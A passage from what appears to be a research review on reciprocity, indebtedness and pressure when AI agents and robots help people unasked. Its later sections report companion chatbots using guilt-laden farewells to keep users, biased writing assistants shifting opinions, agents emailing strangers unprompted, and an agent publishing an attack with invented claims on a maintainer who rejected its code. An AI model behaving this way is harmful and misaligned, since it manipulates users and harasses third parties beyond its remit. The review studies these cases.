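| Number correct | 4.47 | 3.19 |

People did almost twice as much for the computer that had helped them as for another computer. Both groups had received the same useful information, so a good mood after a successful search can't easily explain the difference. A wish to please the researchers can't easily explain it either, because they would have received the colour data from either machine. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people will give something up for a particular machine when refusing would not disadvantage any human.

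The repayment was small, though. People spent an extra 44 seconds on the machine that had helped them, working at about the same pace as the others, roughly ten seconds per comparison. Fogg and Nass treat the higher number of correct answers as a sign of better work, but people working with the machine that had helped them got 4.47 out of 11.0 comparisons right, a smaller share than the others' 3.19 out of 5.9. Unless Fogg and Nass scored everyone on the same set of comparisons, people worked longer but no more carefully.

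The statistics in the paper also look mislabelled. It reports a t value of 14.60 for the number of comparisons. With 19 people in each group, that would put the averages nearly five standard deviations apart, which is hard to believe. The figure looks more like the square of a t value, which would make the gap about 1.2 standard deviations. That is still a large effect, but it is safer to rely on the averages than on the tests.

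Fogg and Nass also found what they call retaliation. After getting mediocre results, people who stayed on the same computer made more mistakes in the colour task and felt worse than those who moved to another. An agent that books the wrong flight might therefore get less cooperation afterwards than one that had done nothing. Fogg and Nass suggest that designers could avoid this by bringing in a different agent after a failure. They also point out that a system might benefit from reciprocity without doing any extra work, because its designers could describe its existing work as a favour.

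The experiment measured repayment and mood, but not indebtedness. People who stayed with the helpful computer reported feeling happier than those who moved, which would be surprising if they had repaid it out of indebtedness. According to Gerritsen and colleagues, participants in Fogg's research did not explicitly say they felt beholden to the computer. They may have returned the favour out of habit, or because they enjoyed working with a machine that had been useful.

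### A replication that found nothing

Gerritsen and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with psychology students at the University of Utah. The students imagined that they had survived a plane crash in the desert and ranked seven salvaged items by importance. A computer offered to look up information on five items of their choice. For some students, it appeared to search all 647 entries in a database, took about 22 seconds, and returned relevant facts, such as that a flashlight also works as a signal at night. For the others, it stopped after 89 entries and about two seconds, and returned facts about the commercial history of early flashlights. It then scored the first group's rankings 47 out of 50 and the second group's 13.

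Next, the computer asked the students to help it learn how humans see colour. They ranked sets of three colours by brightness and could stop whenever they wanted. Each set counted as one favour. The 54 students in the analysis did about 11 favours on average. The computer's helpfulness had no significant effect on the number, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender and personality.

This result is weaker evidence against repayment than it looks. The number of favours varied so much (standard deviation 11.5) that an experiment of this size could reliably detect only a difference of around nine favours or more, and Fogg and Nass had found a gap of about five comparisons. Gerritsen and colleagues also excluded seven students who had done a very large number of favours, because they considered them to be from a different population. This is risky in a study of generosity, because if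 most of the seven had used the helpful computer, excluding them would have hidden the effect.

Nobody in the experiment switched to a different computer, so it also lacked the comparison that made the original informative. And the researchers had told every student at the start that taking part would improve the software, which gave them all a reason to help regardless of what the computer had done.

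Another finding is harder to reconcile with the debt view. Agreeable people tend to return favours more readily, but among students with the helpful computer, the more agreeable ones did fewer favours. Gerritsen and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may be generous only towards other humans. This finding comes from just 24 students, so it may be due to chance.

The researchers' preferred explanation for the failed replication is that computers had become familiar. Students in 2012 had grown up with them, while in 1997 a computer that searched for information for you was a novelty. Heyselaar (2023) takes the position stated in the paper's title, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. If familiarity does weaken social responses, experiments from the 1990s are a poor guide to how people treat desktop computers now. The implications for AI agents are less clear. Agents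 are new, as desktop computers once were, so people may respond to them socially for a while and then stop. But agents also hold conversations, which gives users a reason to keep responding socially after the novelty has gone.

### Robots that ask for something back

Experiments have generally found that people repay robots that help them. In one, people played a trivia game with a robot teammate that gave them either correct or incorrect answers. The robot then asked them to spend 15 minutes on a pattern-recognition task. Of those given correct answers, 60% agreed, compared with 33% of those given incorrect ones. Whether people found the robot competent, warm or trustworthy did not predict whether they agreed, so the effect does not seem to depend on liking the robot.

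But the comparison group got wrong answers from its teammate. Some of the 27-point gap could come from people refusing to help a bad teammate, like the retaliation that Fogg and Nass found, rather than repaying a good one. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a robot that asked for the same 15 minutes without having helped or hindered anyone.

Moberg, Downs and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding reciprocity in human–robot interactions through completion of a pregiving favor*, came closest to repeating Regan's soft-drink experiment with a machine. They had 72 people interact with Pepper, a humanoid robot that later asked them to buy raffle tickets. People were more likely to buy them if Pepper had done them a favour beforehand. This matters for the debt view because the favour came before any request, like the accomplice's bottle of Coke, and repaying it meant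 buying something.

The researchers also recorded activity in the facial muscles used in smiling and frowning, as a sign of whether participants felt good or bad during the interaction. In principle, this could help distinguish gratitude from indebtedness, but people also smile when a robot amuses them and frown when they concentrate. Like Regan's experiment, this one measured repayment but did not establish what feeling motivated it.

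People helped by a robot can become more helpful towards others as well as towards that robot. *Gratitude to robot promotes prosocial behavior* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 582 people in total. In the first, gratitude to a robot made people more helpful towards that robot and towards other robots that had not helped them. In the second, gratitude again made people more helpful towards the robot that had helped them, and also towards humans. In the third, a field experiment, a robot's help made people more helpful towards that robot and towards humans who had not helped them, but not towards other robots.

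People who help the robot that did them a favour may be repaying it. Helping an uninvolved human does not repay the robot, but a general rise in goodwill would explain both kinds of help. The field experiment gives the strongest support for repayment, because people distinguished between the robot that had helped and other robots, as participants in Fogg and Nass's experiment distinguished between two identical computers. However, people in the field experiment also became more helpful towards other people.

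Economic games seem to offer more evidence of reciprocity, but much of it is ambiguous. In one set of experiments using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or take advantage of the other, people reciprocated about as much with robots as with humans. In another, people copied a robot's previous moves although it was choosing at random, and were generous to it only when they were already scoring well. In a game with several rounds, a player can reward cooperation to get more of it without feeling that she owes the robot anything, just as someone might correct an agent's mistakes so that it books better flights next time.

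### What human-like cues change

If people repay a machine because they respond to it as a social partner, they should repay it more when it seems more human, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, studied a different kind of reciprocity, in which people listen to those who have listened to them. Participants judged the distance between two dots on a tablet, saw a partner's estimate, and could then adjust their own towards it. In some rounds the partner did the adjusting instead, changing its estimate either a lot or hardly at all. One group believed their partner was iCub, a humanoid robot that had talked and moved in front of them before the experiment, while the other believed it was a computer. The same algorithms produced both partners' answers, and participants could not see the robot during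 the task.

Participants lost confidence in the robot's accuracy when it deferred to them. But they kept taking its estimates into account, apparently because they did not want to reveal their doubts to a robot that could see their answers. Neither effect appeared with the computer. A brief meeting with a robot was therefore enough to produce something like politeness. However, deferring to someone's judgment is only loosely a favour, and Zonca and colleagues measured influence and confidence, not any feeling of debt.

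In the trivia experiment, by contrast, people agreed to the 15-minute task at similar rates whether a robot or a computer agent asked them. The results may differ because a direct request is itself a strong social cue, so having a face may not add much once a machine has asked for something in words.

Human-like descriptions can also make people grateful to machines. TUN's *Why We Feel Grateful Toward AI and Nature* describes five online experiments with more than 2,000 people in the United States, which Yen-Ping Chang of the University of Tasmania and colleagues published in the journal *Emotion* in May 2026. In one, some participants read that computers may have free will now or soon, while others read a neutral description. The first group was more likely to see computers as responsive partners, and felt more gratitude and trust toward them and a stronger wish to protect them. In another,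 people playing a game with an AI program felt more grateful when it helped them win more often.

The same kind of text made people more attached to the Amazon rainforest and to the Kuroshio Current, which moderates temperatures in Japan and Taiwan. The experiments did not test whether people also felt they owed something in return. People can reasonably feel grateful for a mild winter, but few would say they owed an ocean current for it. Chang thinks gratitude may come from seeing good intentions in the world, and not only from knowing who has benefited you.

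Something that raises gratitude doesn't necessarily raise indebtedness. In the replication by Chan and colleagues, the helper's intentions affected gratitude much more than indebtedness. Peer Community In, which reviewed that replication, adds that the two feelings also had opposite relationships with how much people thought the helper expected in return. A warm, human-sounding agent could therefore make the woman more grateful for her ticket without making her feel that she owed anything for it, and might even make the ticket feel more like a gift.

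### Indebtedness to hotel robots

No published study appears to have directly measured indebtedness to a language model. The closest is a survey about robots that serve hotel guests. In *When thanks have nowhere to go*, Wu, Son and Ko (2026) reasoned that guests can thank or tip a member of staff they are grateful to, but have no obvious way to return a robot's favour. Their gratitude might then remain as a burden, or they might express it through loyalty to the hotel.

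Researchers surveyed 462 people in China who had used a hotel robot, 68% of them within the past year. The guests rated ten statements about indebtedness on a nine-point scale, including that they felt indebted to the robot and that they should do something for it in return. Guests who found the robot more socially engaging felt more indebted, with a standardised link of 0.68 in the researchers' statistical model, where 0 means no link and 1 is usually the strongest possible. Guests who felt more indebted were also more inclined to come back and to recommend the hotel, with a link of 0.62.

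Overall, guests who thought the robot did its job well felt somewhat more indebted to it, as Greenberg's theory would predict. In Wu and colleagues' paper, the simple correlations with indebtedness are 0.33 for performance and 0.19 for novelty. Novelty and performance had a negative link with indebtedness (−0.20) only when the model compared guests who found the robot equally engaging. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that an efficient robot seems more like a tool and so creates less of a debt. But the comparison is difficult to make, because guests who rated a robot highly in one way usually rated it highly in others.

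Human-likeness did not simply increase feelings of indebtedness. The link between a robot's social qualities and indebtedness was 0.54 among guests who saw the robot as less human-like and 0.30 among those who saw it as more human-like, but a test found no significant difference between the underlying effects. The link between indebtedness and loyalty was stronger among guests who saw the robot as more human-like.

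These findings count against the claim that nobody feels indebted to a machine, since how indebted guests said they felt varied with their experience of the robot. But these links only show which guests felt more indebted than others, not how many felt indebted at all. The survey also had no comparison with human staff, and its statements covered help from the robot or the hotel, so some guests may have felt indebted to the hotel.

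Guests may want to return to a hotel because they enjoyed its robot, whether or not they feel indebted. Loyalty correlated more strongly with enjoyment (0.82) and performance (0.77) than with indebtedness (0.58).

People can feel obliged to help robots that have never helped them. In *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?* (2024), people who watched humans and robots helping each other came to feel more obliged to help delivery robots. The effect was larger when they saw robots giving help than when they saw robots receiving it. The observers had no favour to repay, but they had presumably learned that robots are part of a community in which people help each other. If something similar happens with AI agents, a person could feel she ought to cooperate with her agent because others do, even if it had never done anything for her.

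### Turning down a machine's generosity

The norm of reciprocity can also make it feel wrong to refuse a favour. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) provides some evidence that this part of the norm is weaker when a machine offers the favour.

Two experiments included a total of 2,658 people, but only the second, with 1,505 Americans, concerned rejecting offers. It used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Participants rated how socially appropriate it would be to reject each possible division, but did not play the game themselves. They could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what they thought others believed. In some versions, the first player had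 handed the decision to a large language model.

For low offers, whether a person or a language model had proposed the division made no clear difference. For offers of more than half the money, participants thought it more acceptable to reject the language model's proposal. The differences were small, at most about a quarter of a step on a four-step scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate.

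This fits the view that people owe machines less, and it is particularly relevant because the other player never asked for a generous offer. But the language model was acting for a person, who would also lose money if the offer were rejected. Participants may have thought that this person deserved less credit for a generous offer because they had delegated it, which is a judgment about the person rather than the machine. The first experiment, with 1,153 people in the UK, suggests that reservations about delegation extended beyond generous offers. When the other player could not refuse, people rated eight of the eleven possible divisions, including an equal split, as less appropriate if a language model had chosen them.

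The ratings are evidence about norms, which don't always predict behavior. Someone who thinks it acceptable to reject a machine's generous offer may still take the money.

### Unrequested help and later requests

Few of these studies involved entirely unsolicited help, and the one that best isolates repayment to a particular machine did not compare solicited and unsolicited help.

| Study | How the help came about | Main measure |
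|---|---|---|
| Fogg and Nass | Part of the assigned task | Repayment, as colour comparisons |
| Gerritsen and colleagues | The computer offered, and students chose what it looked up | Repayment, as colour rankings |
| Trivia game | Part of the game | Agreement to a 15-minute task |
| Moberg and colleagues | The robot did a favour before asking for anything | Repayment, as raffle tickets |
| Wu and colleagues | Part of a hotel's service | Indebtedness and intended loyalty |
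| Niszczota and Antoniou | A proposed division of money | Acceptability of rejection |

The experiments with computers and robots show that people sometimes give something back to a machine. They do not show that people do so because they feel indebted, since no study measured both indebtedness and repayment. The survey that asked about indebtedness did not observe whether anyone repaid. The experiments also do not refute the argument that help creates no debt when the helper gives nothing up, because people might do a small favour for a useful machine without believing that it had made a sacrifice.

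The machines in the repayment experiments gave people an obvious way to return the help they had received, which may matter a good deal. People could make colour comparisons for Fogg and Nass's computer, give the trivia robot 15 minutes of their time, or buy tickets from Pepper. The woman's agent gets her a seat and asks for nothing, so even if she were willing to return the favour, she might never have the chance. If people didn't repay agents in everyday use, that would not show they were unwilling to.

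A request also changes how people see the earlier help. If an agent found the woman a seat and then asked her to upgrade to a more expensive plan, she might feel more obliged but less grateful, as students did in the shock game reported in *The psychological, computational, and neural foundations of indebtedness*.

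## Is unrequested AI work harder to turn down?

The woman with the cancelled flight may feel that she owes her agent nothing and still find its ticket hard to refuse. We would expect people to refuse unrequested help more often than requested help if it provokes resistance, but less often if they tend to keep what is already done, at least when the work stands unless they undo it. The debt view's prediction is less clear. Refusing a favour can feel rude, but the students in Greenberg and Saxe's library story felt more obligated when they had asked for the book, which suggests that requested help might be harder to turn down.

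### What an acceptance rate hides

If users accept 70% of what an AI agent does unasked, that doesn't show they felt pressured to accept it, because people accept good help too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). If the advice is mostly good, someone who accepts all of it will agree with the AI about as often as someone who checks it carefully.

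A proper test needs two groups that receive identical work, one that asked for it and one that didn't. The experimenter has to decide who asks, since people who choose to ask probably want the help more. Some of the work has to be deliberately poor so that participants have a reason to refuse it. The experimenter should also keep tracking people after they accept, because they may cancel later, or keep the work and regret it.

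In a hypothetical example, an airline cancels the flights of 200 travellers. Half ask an agent to find a seat, and the other half get the same proposals without asking. In each group, 60 of the proposed flights suit the traveller and 40 land after the traveller's meeting has started.

| Invented figures, per 100 travellers | Requested | Unrequested |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a suitable flight (out of 60) | 58 | 50 |
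| Accepted a late flight (out of 40) | 12 | 20 |
| Accepted in total | 70 | 70 |
| Accepted a late flight, then cancelled | 6 | 6 |
| Kept a late flight and regretted it | 4 | 12 |

Travellers who asked for the AI's help and those who didn't both accepted 70% of the flights. But those who didn't ask accepted eight more late flights and eight fewer suitable ones, so the totals were the same. Resistance to unrequested help could explain why they turned down suitable flights, but something else led them to accept late ones. Three times as many of them regretted a flight they kept.

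*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which a quarter of the AI's advice was wrong. Participants followed the AI in 69.5% of trials, and 22% of the advice they followed was wrong. Changing the interface altered how readily they followed advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Between one version and another, the share of correct advice they followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The second version would therefore seem better to anyone who looked only at the correct advice.

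Even if an experiment found the gap shown in the invented table, that would not prove that the travellers felt social pressure. The agent might have persuaded them that the late flight was fine, refusing might have taken more effort than they wanted to make, or the agent's wording might have made refusal feel unkind. Only the last explanation involves a social obligation. The existing evidence is strongest for persuasion and reasonable for effort. The evidence on wording comes mainly from chatbots that tried to keep people talking, not from agents whose help people wanted to refuse.

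### Advice that appears without a request

No published experiment appears to have made the full comparison. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) came close in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could always answer "I don't know". In one experiment, with 843 people, those with access to the AI could ask for its advice on each question. In another, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically.

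| Share of "I don't know" answers, no money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 32% | 2% |
| Advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

Wrong AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether or not people had asked for it. Participants with AI gave that answer slightly more often when they gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, at 8% of the time if they had to request the advice and 7% if they did not. On this evidence, whether people had requested the advice made little difference.

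However, separate experiments tested requested and automatic advice, so people were not randomly assigned to one or the other. Participants who had to ask for advice did so on an average of 5.3 of the six questions when no money was at stake and 4.5 when it was, so they still saw it on most questions. The drop in "I don't know" answers also doesn't directly measure how often people accepted the advice, because they could have ignored it and guessed.

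An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests that persuasion played a part. They asked 812 people how confident they were in each answer. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, although the people with AI were right much less often. If people were only giving in to pressure, they would have no particular reason to feel more confident.

### Comments on a food order

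In *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!*, Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues (2024) tested a voice assistant called Food Genie on 30 people. Each participant ordered three meals of three courses, choosing between two dishes for each course, while a researcher secretly operated the assistant. It made no comment on the first meal. In the "unsolicited" version, after one of the choices, it said the dish was high in cholesterol and asked if the participant would like to reconsider. In the "solicited" version, it waited until the order was complete, said it had feedback on one of the dishes, and asked if the participant wanted to hear it, and everyone said yes.

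The assistant spoke first in both versions, so the experiment compared providing a comment with offering one, rather than unrequested help with help requested in the ordinary sense. Participants did not change their choices significantly more often in one version than in the other (p = 0.153), but 30 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The versions also differed in timing and content, since the offered comment was about salt.

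It is less clear whether unsolicited feedback changed choices at all. Dubiel and colleagues report more changes with either kind of feedback than with none, but also write that unsolicited feedback made people reconsider without changing their selections. Participants did rate the assistant's behaviour as less appropriate when it gave unsolicited feedback than when it gave none.

The interviews reveal more about pressure. One participant felt guilty about not taking the advice because the assistant sounded like a real person, and the researchers write that some people followed it so as not to "upset the agent". Eleven participants found the feedback patronising and unwelcome, and one reacted with "Who are you to be telling me that?" The same remark can evidently make one person uncomfortable about refusing and another want to refuse, a difference that an average across both would hide.

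### Influence on people who refuse

AI help can also persuade people who turn it down. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published the newest large study of biased writing suggestions in *Science Advances*. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*, 2,582 people wrote about contested issues. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons among the topics. The AI suggested continuations that favoured one side, and the views of people who saw them moved towards that side.

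Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that even writers who used none of the AI's suggestions shifted toward its position. If researchers had counted only refusals, these writers would have looked entirely uninfluenced by the AI.

Most participants did not notice the bias. Scientific American reports that telling them about it, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. People who feel pressured usually know it, so social pressure is an unlikely explanation. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and attributes this to people writing the biased views themselves, which is known to change attitudes. That can't be the whole explanation if people who used none of the suggestions also changed their views.

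AIhub's *writing with ai help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. More than 1,500 people wrote about social media with a biased assistant, and most of them did not notice the bias either. Naaman, who worked on both studies, said that writing with the AI "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". The studies show that unrequested suggestions can persuade people, but not that they persuade more than requested ones, because neither study compared the two.

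Suggestions can also steer people who accept only what they agree with. The participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) took up only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Similarly, the woman might turn down three flights and happily take the fourth without the agent ever showing her the night train.

### The effort of saying no

Defaults work partly because undoing them takes effort, and the same is true on a smaller scale when an AI proposes changes to someone's work. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Think Before You Accept* that AI writing tools often return a long list of revisions and then ask only whether to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while choosing among the revisions means judging each one and acting on it.

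In their own experiment, students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion brought in a misapplied or invented theory with fictitious references. The main comparison involved 129 students. Some only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write a reason for each decision.

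| Share of suggestions accepted | No reason required | Written reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |

When students did not have to give reasons for their decisions, they accepted about 73% of the suggestions, and close to half of what they accepted was flawed. Requiring reasons seems to have made them look harder at what they were accepting. It did not simply make it easier to say no, since they had to justify rejections as well as acceptances. Tao and colleagues caution that the experiment does not show the exact mechanism, and many of the written reasons were superficial. But it is hard to see why writing a reason would relieve a sense of obligation to the AI, so inattention is a more natural explanation for the flawed suggestions students accepted.

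Making refusal more laborious has a more mixed effect, because it discourages mistaken refusals as well as justified ones. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels assigned by an AI. When they had to supply the right answer for each label they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and left more of the AI's errors in place. They also changed fewer correct labels to wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%).

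An agent that starts a conversation may not reduce people's sense of control if refusing takes almost no effort. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) studied a chat meant to help people explore a content feed, comparing chats started by the AI with chats people started themselves. Perceived control did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.51). People could dismiss the AI's panel with one tap, and nothing in the feed changed until they clicked. In an earlier part of the research, two participants said that a more proactive version felt like "someone looking over my shoulder".

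### Finished sentences and open questions

The form of the help also affects how much work it saves. In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 15 people each outlined two stories in 45-minute sessions. Suggestions appeared unasked in a sidebar. A second person picked most of them from an AI's drafts while watching the writer on camera. In one session, the suggestions were complete next sentences that writers could add to the story with an "Apply" button. In the other, they were questions about where the plot might go, which writers could "like" but not insert.

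Writers reported more autonomy and a stronger sense of ownership with the questions. They also found the work more mentally demanding, felt more time pressure, and thought the AI had contributed less. Across the sessions, writers who accepted more suggestions tended to feel less autonomous. Accepting finished text might reduce writers' sense of control, or writers who already felt less in control might have accepted more.

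The study does not show that finished sentences are harder to refuse. Acceptance rates for sentences and questions would not be comparable, because applying a sentence changes the story and liking a question does not. Every suggestion was also unrequested, so there was no requested help to compare with. Yin and colleagues measured how people feel about work in which they have accepted help. Some writers who took a good deal from the AI still felt in charge because they had judged each suggestion themselves.

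### Whether asking makes help harder to reject

Unrequested work might be easier to turn down. Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *AToM CoWriter*, after testing a tool that prepares suggestions when a writer stops typing for 20 seconds. Eleven engineers wrote one short story with this tool and another with an ordinary chat window, where they had to ask for help. The researchers had thought that unrequested suggestions might weaken the writers' sense of ownership, but ratings of ownership and control did not differ significantly between the two tools.

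Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the writers felt free to discard the suggestions because they had put no effort into getting them. Someone who has carefully worded a prompt may feel compelled to use the answer even if it isn't quite right, so as not to waste the effort, which is an example of sunk-cost bias. They offer this as a hypothesis for future research and did not compare rejection rates for requested and unrequested suggestions. They also note that both kinds appeared in the same interface and writers often could not tell them apart, which could also explain the result.

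Another ten engineers used two versions of the tool, both of which acted unasked. One version based its suggestions on typing behaviour as well as the text. The engineers opened 20.5% of the suggestions it placed within their text, and 7.4% of those from the other version, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even with the more successful version, they left about four in five of these suggestions unopened, so ignoring the tool was clearly possible, though ignoring a suggestion is easier than reading it and saying no.

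Some of the 21 engineers still disliked the intrusion. One called the tool "meddlesome" but admitted it was helpful to have it thinking in the background. Another appreciated help with phrasing but felt that "my territory was invaded" when the tool showed ideas for the story's theme. Even a small red badge that marked new suggestions made some of them feel short of time. A suggestion can therefore be both easy to reject and unwelcome. Harari and Amir's participants seem to have seen unrequested help the same way, whether the software offered it or provided it.

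To test the hypothesis, an experimenter could have people write a long prompt, a short prompt or none, and then give them all the same flawed paragraph. If the hypothesis is right, those who wrote the long prompt should keep the paragraph most often. Similarly, a woman who spends ten minutes describing her ideal trip could find a mediocre itinerary harder to reject than one she didn't ask for. But a non-refundable ticket she didn't ask for would still be hard to give up, because her money is already spent and people are reluctant to waste money.

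### Guilt appeals from companion apps

Software can also pressure people through the content of its messages. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. They had another AI play the user in short conversations with six popular apps, then sent a goodbye and examined the reply. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

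The researchers then tested the wording in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The companion answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
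|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

All five manipulative replies, including two that the table leaves out, kept people in the conversation longer. Everything else about the conversation's end was the same, so the wording must have caused the difference. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how guilty they had felt, and guilt did not explain the effect of any of the replies. Curiosity explained why people stayed to hear the "one more thing", which was by far the most effective wording. Anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies, as people wrote back to object.

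Politeness may have had an effect that the guilt questions did not measure. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. About 43% of these people answered politely, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. After the plea not to leave, just over half of those who replied were polite. One participant reassured the chatbot with "You take care of yourself too". This is some evidence that wording can make leaving socially harder, because a person who treated the chatbot purely as a tool would have no reason to be polite about leaving.

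These people had little at stake, though, and were ending a conversation rather than turning down help. The companion had not done them a favour, and they lost nothing by leaving. If a booking agent answered a cancellation with "But I found this seat just for you", it would be appealing to something it had actually done, which might make the message more effective or more irritating. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, and needy or coercive wording had the strongest effect. A booking agent that pleaded with its users might therefore delay a few cancellations but drive those users away.

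## When the help reaches people who never chose the agent

People who receive messages or finished work from somebody else's agent can't switch it off, as its user can. They often don't know who installed it, and may not even know that software was involved. Suppose a woman's agent sends her colleague three pages of comments on his draft report, under her name. He may assume that she gave up an evening to write them, and feel more indebted to her than he would if he knew the agent had done it. He has to read some of the comments to find out whether he wants them, and if he doesn't, he still has to think of something polite to say.

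Feeling that he must reply is different from feeling that he owes her something. Under Greenberg's formula, an hour spent on useless comments reduces his net benefit and so should reduce his debt, but he may still feel bound to answer a colleague.

Much of the evidence comes from programmers, who have received a lot of unrequested AI work since 2025 and write about it publicly. Their accounts describe anger, workload and refusals, but none measured indebtedness.

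### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

In AI Village, a project run by the non-profit Sage, several AI agents, each with its own email account, work towards a goal while the public watches. On Christmas Day 2025 the goal was to do random acts of kindness, and one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, began thanking famous programmers. One was Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go and UTF-8, a standard way for computers to store text.

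Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the events from the project's logs. The agent got Pike's address from the record of a change to Go's code and wrote six paragraphs praising his work. It emailed him 15 minutes after sending a similar message to Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, and then started looking for a fourth person to thank.

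Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky with a string of obscenities. He attacked the money and resources that go into AI, and its makers for "taking the time to have your vile machines thank me". He couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. Rich Hickey, who created the language Clojure, got a similar email from another agent. In *Thanks AI!*, Hickey described the email as expressing "an emotion unfelt" and replied with a sarcastic letter of thanks to the AI industry.

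Pike knew the email came from an AI system because it said so. It made no request, and he could not refuse it because he had already received it. His reaction fits the resistance view only loosely. Six paragraphs of praise cast no doubt on his competence, and he lost no choice that he cared about, so neither self-threat nor reactance explains much. He seems to have been insulted that people would use a machine to thank him, and he was already angry about AI.

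Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's creators, responded that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and probably should have done so sooner. He expected the time wasted to be "pretty minimal", which is plausible for one email, but Willison had objected to letting agents write to strangers without any human review. Earlier that autumn, the project's Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors, though the agents had invented most of the addresses.

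It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes the project's own summary, which mentions hundreds of unsolicited emails at Christmas and complaints from van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov. So Pike was not the only recipient who objected, but those who were pleased, or who deleted the email without a thought, had little reason to post about it. We can't infer from four complaints how common such recipients were.

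### The rejected contribution to matplotlib

Anyone can read, reuse and offer to improve the code of open-source software. Outsiders propose changes through pull requests, and the project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide whether to merge them. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a chart-drawing library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun sent the project a small change meant to make its code run faster. Matplotlib requires the involvement of a human who understands the new code, so Shambaugh closed the request.

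Closing it was routine, but the agent then published an article attacking him by name. According to his first post about the incident, which Longterm Wiki has archived, the article attributed his decision to ego and fear of competition, accused him of prejudice, and presented invented details as fact. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a follow-up published the same day, argued that performance improvements "should be welcomed from anyone who can deliver them".

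In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explained why even good code would have been unwelcome. He had found the possible improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change. The project keeps such tasks for beginners, who learn from them and may stay. Publishing the task was a request for help from beginners, and an agent that completed it would have deprived them of the exercise. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to accept from anyone.

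Shambaugh did not give in, and he gives no sign of having felt that he owed the agent anything, but his refusal still drew criticism. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its article. This is only a rough impression, but it points to a kind of pressure that most of the experiments could not detect, because their participants had no audience. A maintainer who feels no debt to software may still hesitate to reject its work if other people might think him unfair.

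The incident is weaker evidence about what agents do when left alone. The anonymous person who ran MJ Rathbun later came forward, described it as a social experiment, and denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. The operator's usual instructions included "you respond, dont ask me", and the file that set the agent's personality contained the line "Don't stand down". In a later post, Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that its operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human posed as an AI at 5%. If the operator ordered the attack, this was a case of a person using an agent to harass a stranger.

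One incident shows that a refusal can lead to a public attack, but not how often this happens. Working that out would also require a count of the agents that didn't attack anyone after maintainers declined their work. MJ Rathbun published an apology within days and made no further attacks.

### Rules, limits and closed submissions

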